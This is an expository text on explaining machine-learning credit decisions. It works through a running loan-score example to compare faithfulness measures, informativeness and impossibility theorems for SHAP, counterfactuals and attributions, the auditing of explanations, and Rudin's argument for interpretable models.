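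Race appeared in that experiment because the researchers allowed it to vary. A lender that wants to give practical advice will hold race and sex fixed, since no letter should suggest changing them. Suppose a lender illegally subtracts 15 points from every woman's score. A woman with an income of 36, a debt share of 20 and three accounts scores 41 instead of 56. The lender writes, "You would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 euros." This is true if her debt share stays the same, and she may spend years trying to earn more. A supervisor with access to the model could change only the sex in her file and see the score rise to 56, but her letter gives her no reason to ask for that test.

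## Faithful explanations and informative ones

The lender's letter to the woman who lost 15 points for her sex was true. Researchers call this kind of truth about the model *faithfulness*. They have studied it more than any other property of explanations, and their measures of it can contradict one another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may tell its reader almost nothing about how the lender decides.

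### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two or did not say which they were testing. "Your income is too low" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, but a poor account of the loan applicant's refusal, because the same income would have been enough without the joint penalty. "You moved recently and have at least four accounts" is faithful, but may strike the applicant as odd.

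A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can do a lot of harm. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. This claim is too strong for the small loan formula, which anyone can check, but it seems right for a black box. If applicants rate a refusal letter as clear and fair, the lender has learned only that the letter is plausible.

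Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

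Jacovi and Goldberg are just as cautious about models that developers call interpretable. Rudin prefers such models partly because people can see the explanation in the calculation itself, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim must be tested like any other. Some researchers treated attention, a mechanism by which certain neural networks weight the words of a text, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on that view.

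It is easy to find inputs for which an explanation method is unfaithful, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves information out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask *how* faithful a method is for a particular task or group of similar inputs. A lender might find that its explanations match the model well for salaried applicants and badly for self-employed ones.

### Measures that disagree

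*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, starts from three published measures of faithfulness. Let s(x) be the strength of the model's support for its decision about a person with data x, and let R be the features named in the explanation.

**Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)**

**Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)**

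**Infidelity = average of (predicted change in s − actual change in s)²**

Sufficiency measures how much support disappears when only the named features are left in the person's data, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when those features are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The tester alters the data in various ways and uses the numbers to predict how much the support will fall each time. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. In the paper's notation, it is E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²], where φ is the list of numbers and I is the alteration.

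For the loan model, we can measure support for refusal as 50 minus the score, which is 14 for the applicant. We remove a feature by replacing its value with that of the baseline person from the SHAP example, who has an income of 40, a debt share of 25, 60 months at the address and 2 accounts.

| Reasons named | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
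|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 51 | 15 | 40 | 4 |
| Address | 55 | 19 | 56 | 20 |
| Income and address | 51 | 15 | 60 | 24 |
| Address and accounts | 35 | −1 | 56 | 20 |

If the lender may name only one reason, income does better on sufficiency and the address does better on comprehensiveness. The recent move has no effect in the file of someone with two accounts, so keeping only the address preserves none of the support for refusal. But removing the address from the applicant's own file cancels the whole penalty.

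Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still give different rankings when two reasons are allowed. The address and the accounts together score far better on sufficiency than any other entry in the table, but on comprehensiveness they score 20, while income and address score 24. Removing the address already eliminates the penalty, so removing the accounts as well adds nothing, while removing the low income adds 4. A lender that chose its reasons by comprehensiveness would therefore send a notice that leaves out the accounts.

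Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on how the tester alters the data. With the signs reversed so that positive values support refusal, the SHAP values are 4 for income, −5 for debt share, 10 for the address and 10 for the accounts. If the tester replaces one feature at a time, each equally often, SHAP is right about income and debt share but predicts a fall of 10 for the address and for the accounts, where the real fall is 20. Its infidelity is (0 + 0 + 100 + 100)/4 = 50. A rival explanation that gives 20 to each of those two features and matches SHAP on the others has an infidelity of zero. If the tester instead always replaces the address and the accounts together, the real fall is still 20. SHAP predicts this correctly and has an infidelity of zero, while the rival predicts 40 and has an infidelity of 400.

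Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same explanations differently. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of the same output, and each measure ranks a different explanation first. They also rewrite eight published measures in a common form. These measures differ in which altered cases they use, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

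In their view, the measures disagree because an explanation such as "address" is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on the recent move, which is true, since the applicant would have got the loan with 12 months at the address. It could also mean that the recent move was enough for a refusal, which is false. Comprehensiveness comes closer to testing the first reading, and sufficiency the second. This view is persuasive, and it leaves faithfulness a factual question, because once a lender has specified what its explanation means, the model's behaviour determines whether it is true.

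### Choosing reasons for a refusal notice

If the general idea of faithfulness isn't enough to choose a measure, the choice has to depend on the setting. Shanklin and colleagues base it on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They try this approach on Baseline Shapley, Nair and colleagues' procedure for adverse action notices. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

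The procedure names the factors, or groups of related features, that have the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking all possible notices of a given length by the average value of the factors each one names. The procedure therefore implies a standard for judging whether one notice is more faithful than another, though Nair and colleagues did not present it that way.

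The reference person is part of that standard, and the setting gives fairly clear guidance on whom to choose. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant it could have approved, so the comparison should be with someone who was approved. Someone who only just qualified, as in one of the official commentary's examples, also shows better where the applicant fell short than someone who qualified easily. The procedure allows such a reference person, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every predictor. In the loan model, a reference person with an income of 60 would give income a value of −24 and put it at the top of the notice, although the applicant's income would have been high enough without the joint penalty.

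It is harder to settle how to treat joint effects. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise the predicted risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 units of the joint effect to each of its two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the predicted risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

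Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but would leave out some factors that lowered the score. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points from anyone who has moved recently *or* has four or more accounts. If an applicant meets both conditions, changing either one leaves the deduction in place, so neither would appear on the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the matter open. A combined reason would deal with both examples, as long as the combination is small enough to state. A supervisor can now ask a lender to justify its reference person and its treatment of joint effects, instead of accepting that the notices "passed a faithfulness test". This matters because Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making creditors state their reasons, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones.

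### Faithful and empty

"We refused you because your score was too low" is true of every applicant who scores below 50, and it depends on both the model and the applicant's own data. But the applicant learns nothing from it that they did not know on opening the letter. US creditors are not allowed to give it as their reason, yet a measure of faithfulness would give no grounds for objecting to it.

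Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper that has also circulated as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a mathematical account of what is missing. They begin with F, the set of all models that the lender might be using as far as the reader knows. The real model is f, the applicant's data are x₀, and E(f, x₀) is the explanation. Two smaller sets matter:

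**F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)**

**F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)**

F_predict contains the models that would have given this applicant the same output. F_explain contains those that would also have produced the same explanation, or for which it would have been valid. If the two sets are the same, the explanation rules out none of these models and is *trivial*. "Your score was too low" is trivial because it is true of every model in F_predict.

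A small example shows how an explanation narrows the possibilities. Suppose the applicant knows the whole loan formula except for the condition under which the lender deducts the 20 points. There are four candidates, and all of them give the applicant a score of 36:

| The lender deducts 20 points for | SHAP values for address and accounts | Approval with 3 accounts? | Approval with 12 months at the address? |
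|---|---|---|---|
| a recent move | −20 and 0 | no | yes |
| four or more accounts | 0 and −20 | yes | no |
| both together | −10 and −10 | yes | yes |
| either one | −10 and −10 | no | no |

The applicant can infer from the SHAP values that the rule is "both together" or "either one". The counterfactual "you would have got the loan with three accounts" narrows it to "four or more accounts" or "both together". An applicant who has the SHAP values and this counterfactual, or both counterfactuals, can identify the true rule, "both together".

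Ruling out *some* models is not enough to make an explanation useful, since a reader may have begun with millions of them. Günther and colleagues therefore require an explanation to make the remaining set less flexible. They measure this by *Rademacher complexity*, a standard tool for studying how well a set of models can fit random noise. Draw n people at random and toss a coin for each, writing σ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the tosses, and repeat many times:

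**Rₙ(F) = average, over people and tosses, of the largest (1/n) × [σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)] for any g in F**

A set with a single model scores 0, because the model matches the tosses only by chance. If outputs run from −1 to +1, a set that can match every pattern of tosses scores 1. An explanation is *informative* if Rₙ(F_explain) is smaller than Rₙ(F_predict).

We can calculate this for the four candidate rules. We write approval as +1 and refusal as −1, give everyone the applicant's income and debts, and assume that the four combinations of recent or older move and few or many accounts are equally common. With n = 1, all four rules agree about people with both characteristics and people with neither, so no choice of rule helps to match the coin. For the other half of the population, at least one rule always matches, so the average is ½. The sentence about three accounts leaves two rules that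 disagree only about people with an older move and many accounts, which lowers the figure to ¼. The SHAP values also leave two rules, but these disagree about half the population, so the figure stays at ½. With n = 2, the SHAP values do lower the figure, but only from 7/16 to 6/16.

### When the model could be almost anything

Few applicants know that the lender uses one of four rules. If they know only that the model is some decision tree, or some smooth function, the common explanation methods are uninformative. Günther and colleagues studied four kinds: gradients, anchors, SHAP values and counterfactuals. A *gradient* is how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "under 12 months at the address and four or more accounts", together with the share of people covered by it who get the same outcome as the applicant.

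| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | there are known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | always, if it covers a real share of people |
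| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | always, for these same kinds of model |

The proof for counterfactuals is the easiest to follow. A decision tree divides people into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same output. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each of the n people in the sample and match every coin toss. A counterfactual adds the information that some other set of data would have led to approval. To fit this, the tree needs only one more box, around that one point, and it can still match every toss. The counterfactual rules out some trees, but those that remain are as flexible as before.

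The same sentence is informative if the tree has at most two levels of questions, because such a tree has at most four boxes. The applicant's own outcome takes up one, leaving three to match the tosses. A counterfactual takes up another, leaving two.

SHAP uses much more of the data, which makes the negative result more surprising. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. The proof assumes continuous data, in which practically no two people share an exact value, so the tiny boxes around the sampled people can exclude every case that affects the SHAP values.

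Credit files don't fit that assumption well, because many people have exactly five accounts. Another result from Günther and colleagues looks better for SHAP. If the lender sorts each of d features into k known bands, SHAP is informative provided that n is at least kᵈ − 1. With four features in ten bands, the minimum is 9,999 people. With twenty features, it is about ten billion times the world's population. Being informative in this technical sense may therefore mean very little in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure *how much* an explanation reveals.

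The positive results are more useful to someone writing a letter. An anchor without exceptions is informative because it describes a whole region. The lender in the running example could write, "We refuse everyone who earns under 50,000 euros, has a debt share of 20% or more, has lived at their address for under 12 months and has four or more accounts." From that sentence, the applicant learns the decision for many other people, however complicated the rest of the model is. A guarantee that no smaller change would have brought approval is informative for the same reason, since anyone closer to the applicant than that would also be refused. But the programs lenders can use to find counterfactuals look for a near case and don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

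A lender could also attest that its explanation changes only gradually within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients then become informative if the model's slope has a known limit. That limit alone is not enough, because a model can have gentle slopes that change direction constantly.

### What the applicant still learns

The theorem does not make "You would have got the loan with three accounts" false, and an applicant who wants to reapply may need to know nothing more. Rademacher complexity averages over people drawn at random, so one fact about one person doesn't affect it, even though that fact can matter a great deal to that person.

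Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they want to judge explanation methods, and that a single explanation is hard to judge. The methods produce explanations by running the model on other cases, so the explanations ought to carry some information about those cases. They add that their negative results hold for any number of uninformative explanations. This is a strong argument against a supervisor who hopes to reconstruct a lender's rule by collecting refusal letters, but a much weaker one against an applicant who wants to know whether closing two accounts would have been enough.

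The results also assume that the reader knows very little about the model, but a lender can tell the reader more. Suppose the lender adds, truthfully, that a higher income, a smaller debt share, a longer stay and fewer accounts never lower anyone's score. The sentence about three accounts then implies that everyone who earns at least 36,000 euros, has a debt share of 20% or less, has been at their address for at least 8 months and has three accounts or fewer must also get the loan. The applicant can use this to advise a neighbour who meets those conditions.

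Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer adds information of this kind. That conclusion follows from the theorems for auditing, but it is too sweeping for a letter to one person, because the theorems don't address whether that person can correct an error in their file or meet a stated condition.

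### What attributions say about a change

An applicant might hope to learn just part of the rule, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for rich sets of models, such as neural networks, one can't reliably infer even this from SHAP values.

Their result covers every attribution method that is *complete* (Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy) and *linear*, meaning that if features don't interact, each gets the value it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the path from the baseline to the applicant. For any attribution to a feature and any behaviour near the applicant, they show that some model in the set has that attribution and that behaviour.

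Income in the loan example shows why. The applicant earns €36,000 and the baseline person earns €40,000. Lender A adds one point for every €1,000 of income. Lender B's score falls by one point as income rises from €36,000 to €37,000, then climbs by five points between €37,000 and €40,000. Both lenders give the applicant four points less for income than the baseline person, so SHAP assigns income a value of −4 for each. But earning €1,000 more would raise the applicant's score with lender A and lower it with lender B.

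Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of hypothesis tests. Someone uses the attribution to decide between two possibilities, for example that a higher income raises the score or that it lowers it. *Specificity* is how often they are right when the first is true, and *sensitivity* how often they are right when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says:

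**Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity**

Tossing a coin gives the right answer 50% of the time in each case, while always answering "raises it" is right 100% of the time in one case and 0% in the other. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

This is a worst case, and few lenders would want a score that falls as income rises. The paper addresses this objection in two ways. First, it considers a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under the paper's conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Second, it reports experiments on five tables of real data, one of them about credit approvals, and three collections of images. Ten neural networks were trained on each dataset to test whether attributions showed which direction a feature should change and whether the output was sensitive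 to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because the questions concerned small changes near the person, which those methods measure directly. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

A lender's remedy is simply to change the income in the file and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether small changes in a feature affect the output. Suppose a lender wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the feature. The paper's formula then gives 1 − 0.6ⁿ as the chance of detecting an effect with n runs, which is 92% for five runs. For ten features that may change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed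 90%. A lender can do that many, but an applicant has no access to the model and has to rely on the lender to ask the right question.

Simple models can also be hard to explain if their features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its proofs with those of Bilodeau and colleagues by saying that its own show standard attributions failing for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It says that attributions to groups of features can avoid this problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender records how long applicants have lived at their address and how long they have banked at the local branch, and the two nearly always match. If the lender's model uses one, retraining could produce an equally accurate model that uses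 the other. A faithful ranking would then change, although nothing had changed for the applicant. Ranking the two features as tied would avoid the switch but leave the ranking incomplete.

### Checking an explanation from outside

So far the lender has honestly reported what its method produced. But a company that controls both the model and the explanation tool can manipulate the results, and the recipients are unlikely to notice.

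In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether people could catch a false explanation by pooling what they were told. They treat a local explanation as a region around a person plus a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. The auditors see a sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received, and can test an explanation only with people who fall inside its region. If the smallest region covers a share λ of the population, the number of cases they need grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

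For the loan model, λ might be comfortably large. Suppose the lender's sentence about recent movers with four or more accounts applies to 5% of applicants. It would then cover about 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and a single approval among those 50 would show that it was false.

With many features, the regions can become too small for this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, with one outcome for the middle sphere and the opposite outcome for the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion, so no consumer group could collect enough letters to find a second person in such a region.

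They conclude that groups of users are *never* in a position to audit explanations in typical high-dimensional settings. Their theorem is narrower. It shows that for every auditing procedure, there is some model and some explanation on which it will probably fail. It also doesn't cover SHAP, since nobody can say which region a set of SHAP values describes. They accept that people can audit anchors on tables with few features, which some lending models use. Passing their audit would not make an explanation trustworthy, because an explanation can match the model everywhere in its region and still mislead in other ways.

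By this reasoning, the list of other people's scores that the expert proposed in CK's case is useful if many people fall within the intervals Dun & Bradstreet has stated, but almost useless if only CK does. An auditor with access to the model doesn't depend on how many real people fall within them, because they can invent as many as they need and see what the model does with each.

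## Simplifying an explanation without making it false

Auditors who can run a lender's model on invented applicants can also test a plain-language summary of the model, by comparing the predictions people make from the summary with the model's decisions. People who read "we refuse applicants who moved recently" will use that sentence to predict decisions about themselves and others. A summary with fewer conditions is easier to remember, but its readers usually make more wrong predictions.

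### Four summaries and eight applicants

The lender in the running example could complete the sentence "We refuse people who..." in at least four ways:

- *Address*: "have lived at their address for under a year."
- *Address and accounts*: "have lived at their address for under a year and have four or more accounts."
- *Address and accounts, or low income*: the same, plus "or have an income figure less than 10 above their debt share."
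- *Full rule*: the same again, except that the address and the accounts do not matter if the income figure is at least 30 above the debt share.

The table shows who would get each prediction right. It lists each applicant's income, debt share, months at the address and number of accounts, in that order. The top row is the refused applicant from the earlier examples.

| Applicant | Score and outcome | Address | Address and accounts | Address and accounts, or low income | Full rule |
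|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 20, 8, 5 | 36, refused | right | right | right | right |
| 36, 20, 8, 2 | 56, approved | wrong | right | right | right |
| 36, 20, 60, 5 | 56, approved | right | right | right | right |
| 36, 20, 60, 2 | 56, approved | right | right | right | right |
| 60, 20, 8, 5 | 60, approved | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 25, 20, 60, 2 | 45, refused | wrong | wrong | right | right |
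| 25, 20, 8, 5 | 25, refused | right | right | right | right |
| 40, 20, 8, 2 | 60, approved | wrong | right | right | right |
| **Correct** | | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

All four summaries are right about the refused applicant, so a lender that checks each letter only against the decision it accompanies would accept any of them. But the address summary is right less often than a guess that everyone gets the loan, which would be right five times out of eight.

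The errors also have different consequences. Three people who read the address summary would expect a refusal and might not apply, although the lender would have approved them. The person with an income of 25 and a long stay at the address would expect approval, apply, and be refused.

A shorter summary is not always less accurate. "We refuse people whose income figure is less than 10 above their debt share" has only one condition and is right about seven of the eight people, but it is wrong about the refused applicant, whose income figure is 16 above the debt share. The exact trade-off applies to the *best* summary of each length. Allowing one more condition can never make the best summary less accurate, because the lender doesn't have to use it.

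### Putting a price on length

A lender could choose a summary systematically by looking for the lowest value of:

**error(g) + λ × size(g)**

Here g is a summary, error(g) is the share of people for whom it doesn't match the lender's decision, size(g) is its number of conditions, and λ is the penalty for each condition. If λ is 0.05, another condition is worth including only if it lowers the error by more than 5 percentage points. Rudin uses a formula of this kind to train short rule-based models, but there an error is a wrong prediction about what a person later did.

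| Summary | Conditions | Error | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Address and accounts | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Address and accounts, or low income | 3 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.575 |
| Full rule | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Low income only | 1 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

The low-income summary is best in both columns because the refused applicant counts as only one person in eight in the formula. A lender writing to this applicant should therefore first discard every summary that is false about them. Of the four that remain, the full rule is best if λ is 0.05, and the summary with the address and accounts is best if λ is 0.15.

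The formula doesn't determine λ, which should reflect how much readers can take in. The error also depends on which applicants the lender counts. If 95% of them had good incomes, long stays and few accounts, all of these summaries would look nearly perfect.

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call an explanation *meaningful* if its intended readers understand it. Their principle of *explanation accuracy* requires that it correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. They acknowledge a tension between the two, since a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to some readers, while a brief one may be easy to understand but incomplete. In their example, a neuroscientist explains the same finding differently to a colleague,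 a student and a parent.

Phillips and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure explanation accuracy, so a lender can't use their principles to decide how many wrong predictions are too many. But they distinguish explanation accuracy from *decision accuracy*, which is whether the system's judgement was correct. Suppose a system refuses an applicant because it counts five accounts, two of which the applicant had closed. A letter citing the five accounts would accurately explain the refusal, even though the refusal was a mistake.

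### Omission, approximation and misrepresentation

Counting errors treats all simplifications alike, but a lender can simplify in at least three ways.

An *omission* leaves out part of an explanation, but what remains is true. "Your recent move counted against you" is true of the refused applicant, but it doesn't mention the accounts.

An *approximation* replaces an exact figure or rule with one that is close to it. If the applicant's debt payments stay the same, an income of 46,000 euros is enough for the loan. If the lender rounds this down to 45,000, an applicant who reapplies at that income will be refused again, because their score will be 49. Rounding it up to 50,000 avoids this but may keep the applicant waiting for a pay rise they don't need. When a lender has to round a target, it should generally choose a figure that would still lead to approval and tell the applicant that slightly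 less may be enough.

A *misrepresentation* describes a calculation that the system does not perform. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could closely imitate its predictions with a rule based on race, and a defendant might then read that the original model predicts an arrest because he is Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. This objection concerns only how COMPAS calculates its scores, which could still differ between racial groups in a way that is unfair.

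Measuring how often a summary predicts the outcome is not a reliable way to detect misrepresentation, because the imitation in Rudin's example may predict very well. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

Omissions can be as harmful as false statements, because readers fill the gaps themselves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes an "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation must be simple enough for its audience without oversimplifying the model's essential features. Which features are essential depends on what the reader is going to do with the explanation.

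A summary should not lead its reader to a false belief that they will act on. For instance, giving only the recent move as the reason is harmless if the applicant just waits and reapplies, but harmful if it stops them from checking the number of accounts. A lender can't know every reader's plans, but it can expect applicants to check their data, challenge the decision, reapply or tell a friend what happened.

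A lender can keep a simplified explanation accurate by saying what it leaves out. "Other factors may also apply" is too vague, because it is true of almost any decision. "A high income can outweigh this" is hardly longer, and from it the person with an income of 60 would learn that applying might be worthwhile. Under NIST's related principle of *knowledge limits*, a system should identify cases it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably. The writer of a summary can likewise state where it stops being true.

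A disclaimer helps when an explanation omits or approximates details, but it doesn't correct a false claim. If a lender says it refused an application because of the applicant's age when age played no part, adding "this is a simplified account" doesn't make the explanation true.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", which would answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Where appropriate, it would favor explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. They developed the idea from earlier research and from work with six nursing staff and six AI experts in Germany. A nurse who sees a list of numbers beside a recommended dose may well need medical reasons more than the numbers.

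The approach suits refused loans less well, because asking "Why does this make sense?" assumes that the decision does make sense. A system built to answer that question could give a plausible reason for a refusal that was actually caused by two closed accounts. Meske and colleagues intend their approach to complement existing methods, and they raise the problem of keeping its explanations faithful.

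### Explanations in layers

One way to serve different readers is to give a short explanation first and let them ask for more detail. The lender could arrange its explanation like this:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | "We refused you because you have lived at your address for 8 months and have 5 credit accounts. Neither would have counted against you without the other." |
| Rule | "We deduct 20 points from anyone with under 12 months at their address and four or more accounts. A high enough income can make up for this. We also refuse people without the deduction if their income is too low for their debts." |
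| Calculation | The formula, the applicant's four figures with their sources, the score of 36 and the cut-off of 50 |

Layering differs from the neuroscientist's approach because the same reader can move from one version to the next and compare them. It works only if the lower layers add to the upper ones without contradicting them. A letter that begins "We do not lend to people who have moved in the last year" and mentions the accounts on page three will mislead everyone who stops after the first line. The top layer also has to mention any data the applicant might want to correct, since people with no reason to doubt a decision are unlikely to read on.

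For a large black-box model, the bottom layer must contain either the model itself, which nobody can follow, or another approximation. An interpretable model avoids this problem, and Rudin notes that even a large set of logical rules can give short explanations of individual decisions. If one rule in a list of 200 decides a case, the lender can quote that rule exactly, although it may have to add that no earlier rule in the list applied.

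### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions. The argument has four steps:

1. A simplified explanation of a black box must disagree with it in some cases. If it never did, the organisation could use the explanation as its model.
2. The person who receives the explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
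3. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or prior offences, interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes.
4. So organisations should use interpretable models, which provide exact explanations of themselves.

The first step holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but not for a true statement about part of it. A statement such as "you would have got the loan with three accounts" can be exactly right even if the model is a black box. Rudin replies that such counterfactuals are usually not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help anyone combine the model with information it lacks. For example, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge could see this if the model were transparent.

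A lender can run its model to check whether an explanation predicts the right outcome for a particular applicant, but the applicant can't. Even if the prediction is correct, the explanation may still name the wrong features.

The third step is a factual claim, and Rudin's evidence for it includes the short rule list that matched COMPAS on Florida data and a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed no worse than the black boxes on these data. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the researchers correct their data, which improved the predictions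 much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Let F be all the models a lender might use, and consider those that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

**R(ε) = all models in F whose error is at most the lowest error + ε**

Researchers call this the *Rashomon set*. It is often large because the data are limited. If only a few past borrowers had been at their address for 10 or 11 months, the lender could not tell from its records whether the threshold for the joint penalty should be 10 months or 12. Every other number in the formula would be similarly uncertain. Rudin argues that a large set of accurate and varied models probably includes a simple one. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs to hold up.

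When the Rashomon set is large, one model might refuse a person with 11 months at the address while another that is just as accurate approves them. The applicant would not learn this even from a complete explanation of the lender's chosen model.

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

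### How much accuracy is lost

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish a model's *predictive accuracy* from the *descriptive accuracy* of an interpretation of it. Interpretable models allow high descriptive accuracy but may have lower predictive accuracy. In lending, lower predictive accuracy would harm applicants as well as the lender, because the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid.

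Recent comparisons on credit data mostly use logistic regression, the method behind traditional scorecards, as the interpretable option. Their measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Its black boxes include CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN-3, a neural network already trained on other tables, so that it can make predictions from a lender's records without further training. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses Taiwanese credit card data, also among the 14 sets, and survey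 data from four East African countries. The East African data record who has a bank account, which the researchers used as a stand-in because they knew of no public African default data with enough personal characteristics.

| Data | Logistic regression | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 loan datasets | 0.715 | 0.750 (CatBoost), 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |
| Taiwan, defaults | 0.719 | 0.775 (XGBoost) |
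| East Africa, bank accounts | 0.854 | 0.873 (XGBoost) |

On average, TabPFN-3 would put about 76 of every 100 pairs of borrowers in the right order, and logistic regression about 71, a substantial difference for a large lender. But ranking borrowers is only one kind of accuracy. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Baesens and colleagues note that the underestimate matters less for approving loans than for managing a bank's overall risk, and that lenders can correct it afterwards.

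These results count against the view that a traditional scorecard is always good enough. They are weaker evidence against Rudin, whose claim is about the best interpretable model a skilled analyst can build. Neither comparison included *additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature and can also include terms for pairs of features. The loan formula is such a model, with one term for income, one for debt share, and one for the address and accounts together. A plain logistic regression could not represent that last term unless an analyst added it.

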